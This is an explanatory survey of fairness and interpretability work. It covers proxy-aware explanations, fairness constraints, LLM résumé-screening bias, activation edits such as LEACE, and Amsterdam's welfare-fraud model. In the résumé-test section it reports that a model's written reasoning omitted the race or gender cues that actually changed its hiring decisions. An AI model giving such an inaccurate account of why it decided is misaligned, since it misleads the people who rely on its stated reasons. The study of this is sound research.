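When both parents share the child's race, the natural explanation for an approval is that match, which the agency is allowed to consider. But two parents who share the child's race also share a race with each other. The agency therefore approves every same-race couple and rejects every mixed-race couple.

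Someone could read this rule in full and still miss what it does, although being able to read the whole rule is the usual argument for models that need no separate explanation. Links between features can also make a fair rule look unfair. Suppose a training course accepts people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. The rule mentions a protected feature, but only employed people can be on maternity leave, so the rule depends on employment alone.

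Cooper and Bousdira define an explanation as a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the decision, given the links between features. They also discard any explanation covered by a more general one. The only explanation left for the approval above is that the parents share a race, so the decision counts as unfair.

This handles proxies that follow from strict logic, provided that someone lists the links, but not statistical proxies such as an address that matches group membership 90% of the time. It may also require a lot of computation. Checking whether changing the protected features ever changes a decision is already as hard as a well-known class of difficult logic problems. The paper's upper bound for checking that every decision has a fair explanation is three levels higher in the standard hierarchy of computational difficulty.

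### Explanations before and after a constraint

An explanation of the original model may also stop being accurate once a developer has imposed a fairness constraint. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, measured how much SHAP's ranking of features changed. They were concerned that doctors might not trust a model whose explanations shifted. They used three datasets:

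- **Urinary infections:** seven yes-or-no features of feverish children aged two or under, with 387 test cases. Researchers had built a risk calculator from these data that originally included race, until later analysis found that this perpetuated racial disparities in treatment.
- **COMPAS:** nine features and 2,037 test cases.
- **Bleeding:** 210 features of heart patients taking anticoagulants, with 15,959 test cases.

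On each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They then retrained each model with exponentiated gradient, requiring equalized odds between Black people and everyone else. They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value and compared the rankings before and after retraining.

The constraint narrowed the gaps on the two datasets where they were large. On infections, the larger of the two equalized odds gaps fell from 29–54 points to 3–16, and accuracy fell by 6 to 13 points. On COMPAS, the larger gap fell from 31–40 points to 3–7, and accuracy fell by 1 or 2 points, except for the neural network, which lost 9. On bleeding, no gap was above 8 points before the constraint was applied, and accuracy did not change.

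The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means that the order of the features stayed the same and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated:

| Model | Infections: Black | Infections: others | COMPAS: Black | COMPAS: others | Bleeding: Black | Bleeding: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
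| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Neural network | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

With seven features, a correlation of 0.96 means two neighbouring features swapped places. A correlation of 0.57 means much more reshuffling, such as the first feature swapping with the third, the fourth with the sixth, and the fifth with the seventh. Rankings generally changed least for logistic regression, the easiest of the four models to interpret. The amount of change could also differ between the two racial groups, as it did for the random forest on COMPAS.

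The lowest correlation is not very informative, however, because it relies on a ranking of the features behind a nearly constant prediction. The constrained neural network detected only 1% of infections, down from 52%, so it had become fair by predicting that almost nobody was infected.

The paper's significance tests are misleading too. They test whether the two rankings are unrelated, and when they fail to rule this out, the paper treats the result as evidence that the rankings differ. With so few features, even a correlation of 0.89 can fail a strict version of the test. A better comparison would retrain the ordinary model, without any constraint, on a new sample and measure how much its ranking changed, but the paper does not report one.

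The stable rankings on the bleeding data should also be treated with caution. Only about 560 of the 24,468 patients (2.3%) had a major bleed. Yet the logistic regression's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half of the 15,959 test cases were bleeds, so the test set must contain repeated or artificial cases. If copies of the same patients were also in the training data, that would explain why the other three models were 98% or 99% accurate.

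Despite these problems, the COMPAS results suggest that a constraint can noticeably change what a complex model relies on, even when accuracy hardly changes. A developer therefore can't assume that an attribution made before a fix will still describe the model afterwards.

### Using attribution to judge a fairness method

A change in what a model relies on can be evidence of new discrimination. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) uses attributions to argue that some fair-learning methods create it.

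Grabowicz and colleagues imagine a lender whose clerks set interest rates by salary and race. The average rate is 10%, and the clerks charge white borrowers one point less and non-white borrowers one point more, a gap of two points. Salary is unrelated to race, but the wealth of a borrower's neighbourhood has a correlation of 0.6 with being white. The clerks ignore neighbourhood. If a developer deletes race and fits a linear model to the clerks' decisions, the model gives neighbourhood wealth a weight of −0.6. White borrowers then pay 0.72 points less on average than non-white borrowers, and anyone in a poor neighbourhood pays more, whatever their race. They call this induced discrimination, which occurs when a feature associated with the protected attribute gains influence it did not have in the original decisions.

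Their remedy keeps the protected attribute during training and averages it out afterwards:

1. Train the model on all the features, including the protected attribute z.
2. For each new applicant, calculate the prediction for every possible value of z.
3. Average those predictions, weighting each value of z by its share of the population.

In the lending example, the full model learns the clerks' rule exactly and gives neighbourhood no weight. Averaging its predictions over race then gives everyone a rate that depends only on salary. The method also works in the example with two proxies. If the training data include group membership, the model can predict the past decisions perfectly from that alone, without the address or the school. Averaging then gives everyone a score of 0.5, which removes the gap without anyone having to find the proxies.

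This relies on the model attributing the group's effect to the protected attribute during training. If the model splits the effect between group membership and its proxies, the proxies' share remains after averaging.

Grabowicz and colleagues compared their remedy with other methods in two simulations. In one, past decisions depended on group membership and two other features. Deleting the protected attribute increased the influence of whichever feature was correlated with it, as in the lending example. In the other, past decisions depended only on one legitimate feature, which had a correlation of 0.5 with group membership. A second feature had no effect on the outcome. As the researchers strengthened this second feature's correlation with group membership, models trained with exponentiated gradient relied on it more, which let them offset one group's advantage on the legitimate feature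 while still using that feature for prediction.

The same problem arises in Lipton and colleagues' example of an employer's model that favoured long hair. In both cases, the groups' acceptance rates can look fair, and attribution reveals how the model produced them. This is probably the strongest case for using explanations in this field, though attribution helps a developer reject a repair more than design one.

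The results on real data depend heavily on the definition of induced discrimination. On Adult and a version of COMPAS that the researchers altered to increase its racial bias, their remedy preserved the influence of the features most correlated with the protected attribute. Most competing methods had smaller demographic parity gaps, but they were significantly less accurate and either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of a correlated feature.

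On Adult, however, the remedy preserved the influence of being a husband, a feature that reveals a person's sex. Preserving that influence is desirable only if marital status is a legitimate reason for the decision. Grabowicz and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest correcting a tainted feature first. If discrimination has lowered some people's salaries, for example, a bank should estimate what they would have earned without it before using salary to set interest rates. But the attributions can't show which features are tainted, so someone has to decide that using knowledge from outside the model.

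An explanation can also hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that after-the-fact methods with only black-box access cannot reliably certify that a model is fair.

### Explaining and repairing at once

Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, try to turn an explanation directly into a repair. They use a criterion of individual fairness: a decision is unfair if it would change when only the person's protected attribute, and anything that depends on it, changes. Their tool, Remi, works in four steps:

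1. Make a copy of each person with the protected attribute switched, and adjust any features that depend on it. For example, if a man's sex changes, "husband" becomes "wife".
2. Run the original and the copy through the model, and label the pair unfair if the decisions differ.
3. Train a decision tree to predict which people belong to unfair pairs.
4. Turn the tree's unfair branches into rules, and send anyone who matches a rule to a human reviewer instead of letting the model decide.

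Their first example is a simple hiring program that never uses ethnicity. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience exceed their college's rank minus five. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group worsens a person's college rank by five places. An applicant outside that group with 13 years of experience and a degree from the 16th-ranked college is hired, because 13 is more than 11. If the same applicant belonged to that group, they would have gone to the 21st-ranked college and been rejected, because 13 is less than 16.

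Among 30,000 simulated applicants, Remi found 2,250 whose decision would change in this way. Its 97 rules covered 98% of these 2,250 applicants. One rule covered 301 people, with 12 to 15 years of experience and college ranks of about 15 to 17. A person can read this rule and see how ethnicity affects hiring through college rank.

Using the rules as guardrails reduced unfair decisions from 2,250 to 2. But the rules also sent 2,670 applicants to a reviewer even though the decisions about them would not have changed, and these were more than half of the applicants stopped. This is hard to reconcile with the precision of about 99% that the paper reports when it extracts the rules. About 16% of all applicants would need a human decision, and the reviewers might be biased themselves.

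The method worked better on some other simple programs. In one that predicts reoffending, all 206 unfair decisions involved people aged 20 or under with at most three previous offences, so a single rule covered them. Sending those people to a reviewer removed the problem with no false alarms. Remi also found 582 unfair decisions in a hiring program that was supposed to have been repaired. This is useful evidence about whether other routes to unfairness remain after a fix, and ordinary attribution does not provide it.

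Akash and colleagues then applied Remi to 20 neural networks trained on Adult and on bank marketing data. On Adult, the guardrails reduced unfair decisions by 42% to 56% when the search tool Themis was used to find them, and by 87% to 95% when another tool, LIMI, was used. LIMI's percentages are higher mostly because it found more unfair cases at the start. For one network, Themis found 7,173 and LIMI found 38,049, but about 4,100 to 4,300 remained with either tool. The guardrails preserved the networks' accuracy, whereas retraining on the unfair cases sometimes produced a model that identified no high earners.

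Remi's criterion can miss a large gap between groups. In the example with two proxies, switching an applicant's group changes no decisions, because the model uses only the address. Remi would therefore miss an 80-point gap unless someone specified that address depends on group. In the hiring program, the researchers knew exactly how college rank depended on ethnicity. For the neural networks, they acknowledge they may not know all such links, so some of the altered copies may be unrealistic. They also describe Remi as a tool for auditing and building guardrails, since its rules cover only the kinds of cases the search has found and do not prove that a model is fair overall.

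The rules also become much less useful as explanations when the model is opaque. With one of the search tools, each network trained on Adult needed about 450 rules, averaging 14 to 19 conditions each, which covered 41% to 84% of the unfair cases found. Few people could learn much from reading them. The guardrails still work because software can check every condition without anyone understanding the pattern.

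## Language models that screen job applicants: editing internal representations

An employer can give a large language model a job description and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. Some models accept Black and White applicants with identical résumés at different rates, even when the prompt forbids discrimination. Researchers nearly closed such gaps in four models by finding where each model represents race and gender and setting those representations to a neutral value. Unlike the attribution methods, finding these representations leads directly to a repair. The repair makes a model treat matching résumés alike, but it does not ensure equal acceptance rates among real applicants from different groups.

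### What an employer can change

An employer usually buys a language model that another company trained, so it can't add a constraint during training as FairGBM does. Reweighting requires a table of past applicants with recorded outcomes, but a language model learns mostly from general text. Group thresholds require a score, but the model answers "Yes" or "No". An employer that runs the model on its own computers could use the probability of "Yes" as a score, but it would still have to know each applicant's race and sex.

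Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest remedy, but it often fails. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models all continued to favour women in a Japanese hiring test after being told to disregard the candidate's name and gender. Legal pressure to find a better remedy is growing. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

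### Which groups the models favour

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models pairs of profiles that differed only in the applicant's name and asked whether to invite each person to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 Black–White pairs, and 13 of the models also judged 48,048 pairs of men and women. The table shows the gaps in percentage points for the oldest model, the one with the largest race gap, and the four from 2026. Positive numbers favour Black or female applicants:

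| Model | Release | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Neither gap for GPT-5.4-mini is statistically significant. No model after GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White or male applicants.

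The reversal probably comes from post-training, in which developers further train a model on curated examples of good behaviour. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after this step. Post-training made the advantages of female and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled a penalty for disabled candidates. In Olmo-3-32B, the change was close to zero in the early layers. In the deeper layers, the representations of being female or Black raised the odds of hiring after post-training, while that of disability lowered them.

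Other outputs can show a different bias. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 3% on average, although the work histories were identical. Part of the difference came from the wording, which described men in terms such as "decisive" and women in terms such as "empathetic". *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that most models rated women as more hirable but recommended lower pay for them.

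### The résumé test

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that simple tests understated the problem. They made versions of real information technology résumés with names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. Most of their tests used 111 résumés, so changing one decision moved a group's acceptance rate by about half a percentage point.

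Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions: a reminder that discrimination is illegal, a stronger warning about legal consequences, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement of fair hiring principles. No run omitted the instructions, so the results show only the gaps that remained with them. In the simple version of the test, the race gap averaged less than 2 points for all seven models. GPT-4o still favoured women by almost 4 points.

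The realistic version added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the race gap grew to 8.9 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, 8.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.6 for GPT-4o, in each case favouring Black applicants. Meta's page contains phrases about diversity, but deleting them left gaps of similar size.

No single instruction worked best for every model. Mistral Small 24B had a gap of 4 points under the warning about legal consequences, compared with 13 to 15 points under the other three instructions. Gemini's gap under the same warning was 11 points, twice its gap under the request to check for hidden assumptions.

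Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer shrank the race gaps, though GPT-4o's was still almost 4 points. When the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps averaged 5 to 8 points. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in these tests.) Under one instruction, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black applicants and 6.3% of White applicants. Although that gap is only about 6 points, the acceptance rate for White applicants is half the rate for Black applicants, far below the 80% that US guidance recommends.

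Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either. In one example, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government IT experience was transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because that experience was not at modern technology companies.

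Deleting names would not solve the problem either. In another test, the only sign of an applicant's race was membership of an alumni network, either for a historically Black college such as Howard or for a mostly White university such as Georgetown. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small 24B each favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points on average. A college is a plausible proxy for race, although, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, colleges also differ in other ways.

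### Race and gender as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Gemma 2B, a small model with 18 layers, each list has 2,048 numbers. An activation is therefore a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, and a single coordinate usually has no clear meaning.

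A concept often corresponds to a direction in this space, and that direction may combine many coordinates. To find the direction for gender, a researcher can run many texts about women and many about men through the model, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The position of a new activation along that direction indicates how strongly it is associated with one gender or the other.

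Karvonen and Marks found race and gender directions using an existing set of short decision scenarios written by a language model, with no real résumés. They then edited the model's activations as it read each résumé:

1. At each layer, average the activations for the two groups, giving r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
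3. Calculate the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. Replace the activation v of every token with v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the White-associated texts average 3 along the race direction u and the Black-associated texts average 1. The midpoint is 2, so the edit moves tokens at 3.4 and 0.7 to 2. It doesn't change the components perpendicular to u. Setting the position along u to zero would be simpler, but in early trials this stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

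The method needs access to activations, so Karvonen and Marks tested it only on four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An employer using a closed model would need the vendor to make the edit.

### What the edit changed

The table gives the race gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions, with positive numbers favouring Black applicants. It also shows the overall acceptance rate with Meta's details and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after the edit:

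| Model | Gap: simple test | Gap: Meta's details | Gap: after the edit | Acceptance rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.9% → 79.8% |

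The edit worked about as well with General Motors' details and a demand for top candidates. It also reduced the college gaps to 1.0 point for Mistral and 2.1 points for Gemma-3 12B, with both models now favouring the mostly White universities. This is good evidence that the direction captures more than a list of names, because the scenarios used to find it did not involve colleges.

The averages make the edit look more reliable than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Karvonen and Marks report that the edit always brought bias below 2.5%. This is true of the averages, but under one instruction Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit, up from 3.6 before it.

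The edit also changed how strict some models were. Mistral's gap closed because its acceptance rate for Black applicants fell from 46% to 33%, while the rate for White applicants stayed at about 33%. Gemma-3 12B had accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black applicants, and after the edit it accepted 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but removing a preference for one group would not by itself raise both rates. An employer that edits a model should therefore check each group's acceptance rate as well as the gap between them.

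### Erasure with a guarantee

The evidence for the edit is experimental. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) provides a stronger assurance by showing that no linear predictor can detect a protected attribute exactly when every group has the same average activation.

If all groups have the same average activation, no linear predictor can identify a person's group better than a constant guess. A linear predictor's average output for a group is its output at the group's average activation, so its average output is the same for every group. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at that average output, so always guessing that output does at least as well. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that if no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, the averages must be equal.

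Many edits equalize the averages, including earlier versions of null-space projection. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. For two groups, let δ be the difference between their average activations, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to

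r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and the groups' averages differ by one unit on the first coordinate only. Setting the first coordinate to 0 would equalize the averages, but it would also discard the part of that coordinate that the second predicts. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with half the second, which is the best linear estimate of the first from the second. The average squared change is 0.75, compared with 1 for setting the coordinate to 0.

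Karvonen and Marks's edit lacks this guarantee. Because step 2 divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, u usually points in a slightly different direction from the difference between the groups' averages. Fixing everyone's position along u therefore leaves some of that difference. Karvonen and Marks also calculate the averages from the synthetic scenarios, and LEACE guarantees equal averages only on the data used to calculate them.

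### What a linear guarantee leaves out

A non-linear predictor can recover an attribute even when the groups have equal averages. In the six-row example from tensor factorization, both groups average zero, so LEACE would leave the data unchanged, but taking absolute values identifies everyone's group. A language model's layers are non-linear, so a later layer could in principle make the same calculation.

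Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block every non-linear predictor without destroying useful information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) illustrates the trade-off on word representations, from which gender became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a non-linear method whose guarantees hold only under stated conditions on the whole population.

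Belrose and colleagues also extended LEACE to every layer of a language model, fitting each layer's edit after applying the earlier ones. Removing information about parts of speech raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect. The damage depends on how much a model relies on the removed concept, and the MMLU scores suggest that most models rely little on race and gender.

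In a test on professional biographies, the linear guarantee did not ensure fair decisions. A classifier predicted each person's profession from representations produced by BERT, an older language model. For each profession, the researchers measured the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between the shares of women and men whom the classifier identified correctly. They then combined the gaps using a root mean square. LEACE reduced the combined gap from 19.8 points to 8.4, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% but the gap rose to 15.8 points. The guarantee still held after refitting, so the classifier must have widened the gap without any linear information about gender overall.

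### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

Both methods need examples labelled by race or gender to find a direction. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead looked for whatever a classifier was using and asked whether it should matter. Their test also used biographies, but the training data contained only male professors and female nurses. A classifier could do equally well by learning profession or gender, and the labels did not show which one the researchers wanted.

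The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. To make its activations readable, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢvᵢ.

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active it is, and most of the fᵢ are zero. A feature often responds to something recognizable, such as words associated with women. The repair had four steps:

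1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the most influential ones. There were 67.
2. Look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and judge whether it is relevant to a person's profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the original data.

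The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" below is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy on profession among the four groups:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
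| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them using gender labels. After retraining, the classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data. Its accuracy was then at least 89% for every group, so the accuracy gap between men and women in either profession was at most 11 points. Removing individual neurons, the model's own units, worked much less well, and the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

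This experiment comes closest to meeting the five requirements for an explanation that can guide a repair. It located the routes by which gender entered, and retraining did not reopen them, even though gender still predicted the training labels perfectly. In the lending example with two proxies, by contrast, deleting the address led the retrained model to use the school instead.

It was also an easy case. The researchers judged the features themselves, and they knew what to look for because they had built the test around gender. The test involved two professions and 67 features, but a hiring decision could depend on many more features. It is also harder to decide whether a feature for a particular college or a career break is relevant to a job than whether one for female pronouns is relevant to being a nurse. Finally, the autoencoders failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations,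 and nobody can inspect what they leave out.

### Whether a direction carries over to another task

Karvonen and Marks's directions carried over from synthetic scenarios to real résumés, but Nguyen and Tan had much less success in an earlier study, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025). They tested Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B on invented applicants for university places and jobs. Gemma favoured applicants with White and Asian names, and its bias in hiring more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate.

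The researchers searched for a race subspace, a set of directions along which swapping two applicants' activations would change the decision just as swapping their names did. In Gemma, the best subspace had 500 dimensions and predicted the effect of a new name about 85% of the time. To remove bias, they replaced each applicant's position in the subspace with the average over all races.

They measured bias by giving the same qualifications to applicants of four races and calculating how much the decisions varied. The scale runs from 0, when race never affects the decision, to 50, when the model always accepts applicants of two races and rejects those of the other two. Averaging reduced Gemma's bias in admissions from 13.5 to 5.8. Using the subspace found in admissions also reduced bias in hiring, from 7.3 to 2.7, and raised the acceptance rate by 4 points.

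But the subspace failed when the researchers presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list. Bias fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but only because Gemma's acceptance rate dropped from 41% to 4%. In LLaMA, the subspace did not meaningfully reduce bias in any new setting.

Several differences might explain why the later edit generalized better. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited one direction per attribute at every token and layer. Nguyen and Tan replaced 500 dimensions at a single layer, on the last token before the answer, where information about race may be mixed with information about the format of the question. No experiment has tested these explanations separately in this setting, so an employer that changes its prompt should test the edited model again.

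An edit for one attribute also won't necessarily correct bias involving another. Karvonen and Marks neutralized only race and gender, each with two groups, and measured only interview decisions. Correcting the disability penalty that Wang and colleagues found would probably require a separate direction, and the salary differences that Keita and colleagues found would need a separate test.

### Which rates become equal

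The résumé test gives every group the same qualifications, so a model that ignores race accepts all groups at the same rate. Among real applicants, qualifications can differ between groups, so such a model can still accept them at different rates, leaving a demographic parity gap. Even a perfect classifier leaves this gap when the groups' shares of qualified people differ. The edit is therefore meant to enforce something closer to individual fairness, the criterion behind the auditing tool Remi.

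Complete erasure would go further than ignoring names, because it would also remove anything else in the activations that is linearly related to race, including some information about experience. LEACE's equal averages then resemble demographic parity but don't guarantee it, and neither did the covariance constraint on support vector machines.

Equal averages also conflict with the corresponding version of equalized odds, as He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove. Suppose a linear score averages m₁ for qualified people and m₀ for unqualified people in both groups. If the qualified shares of the groups are π_A and π_B, the difference between the groups' overall averages is

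(π_A − π_B)(m₁ − m₀).

Suppose qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and so do unqualified people. The groups' overall averages are then equal only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the score doesn't separate qualified from unqualified people on average. For example, if 60% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, and qualified people average 1 and unqualified people average 0, the groups average 0.6 and 0.3. LEACE has to remove that difference, so it must either stop the score from separating qualified from unqualified people on average or give qualified or unqualified people different average scores depending on their group.

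He and colleagues tested this on photographs and chest X-rays. In every model they tried on the photographs, the protected attribute was still detectable after LEACE among images with the same task label. Their alternative, which equalizes the groups' averages separately for each task label, preserved more of the information needed for the task. Using it in hiring would require a sample of applicants labelled by both group and true suitability, which an employer that has just bought a model rarely has.

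## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: an interpretable model tested in use

Amsterdam tried to avoid the problems of an opaque model by building a readable one, called Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The first version wrongly flagged too many migrants. Reweighting the training data seemed to correct this, but in a live pilot the errors fell more heavily on Dutch citizens and women, and the city abandoned the model. Because the model was readable, it was easier to debate its features and trace individual scores. But the city and outside reporters found the bias by counting wrongly flagged people, which works just as well on an opaque model.

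### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation added afterwards can't match an opaque model everywhere, because it could then replace the model. An explanation that matches the model's answers for 90% of people is wrong about the other 10%.

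Rudin also thinks that readable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones on tables of records with meaningful features, contrary to common belief. One of her examples is a rule that predicts a defendant will be arrested again if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On the Broward County data, this rule is about as accurate as COMPAS.

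Anyone can see from the rule that it uses age and sex, but not how often it wrongly rates Black and white defendants as high-risk. That also depends on data about the defendants' ages, records and later arrests, which the rule doesn't contain.

### A score made of curves

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a form of gradient boosting that keeps the features separate. In its simplest version, the score is

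ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅),

where p is the estimated probability that an application needs investigation, b is a constant, and each f is a curve for one feature. Training takes the features in turn, and each new tree is very small and uses only one of them. After many rounds, the software adds up all the trees for a feature to get its curve. Some versions also include terms for pairs of features, which a person can read as a coloured grid.

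Smart Check flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56. Suppose the constant is −0.4, and an applicant gets +0.3 for having received benefits before, −0.1 for assets, +0.5 for having several addresses on file, and nothing for the other features. The total is 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.57, so the model flags the application. If the addresses contributed only +0.1, the probability would be 0.48 and the model would not flag it. The model computes its score from these exact contributions, whereas LIME's contributions come from an approximation of an opaque model.

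### Choosing the features

MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated Smart Check. Their main story is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), and the statistical analysis is in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports).

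The city began designing the model in 2019. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants while finding errors in a larger share of their applications. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

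The model used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in its Algorithm Register, also lists information about income and housing. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

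The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labelled more than half of them "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. A model trained on such data can reproduce caseworkers' mistakes even if its curves are easy to read.

### The first version

The city ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then checked the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

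| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Not being flagged is the favourable decision, so the first row shows a demographic parity gap of 18 percentage points and the third row shows an equal opportunity gap of 18 points. The last row shows a gap in the opposite direction, since a flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

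The city chose to equalize the second row, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that unjustified investigations are a burden that groups should bear equally. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes.

A model that meets this criterion can still treat honest applicants unequally. The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigation. If the city had reduced the percentage of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. The smaller the share of honest applicants in a group, the larger the fraction of them the criterion allows the model to flag.

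The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organizations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

### Reweighting the past investigations

The developers corrected the model by changing the weights of four kinds of training example. Among applications that needed investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse for the other applications.

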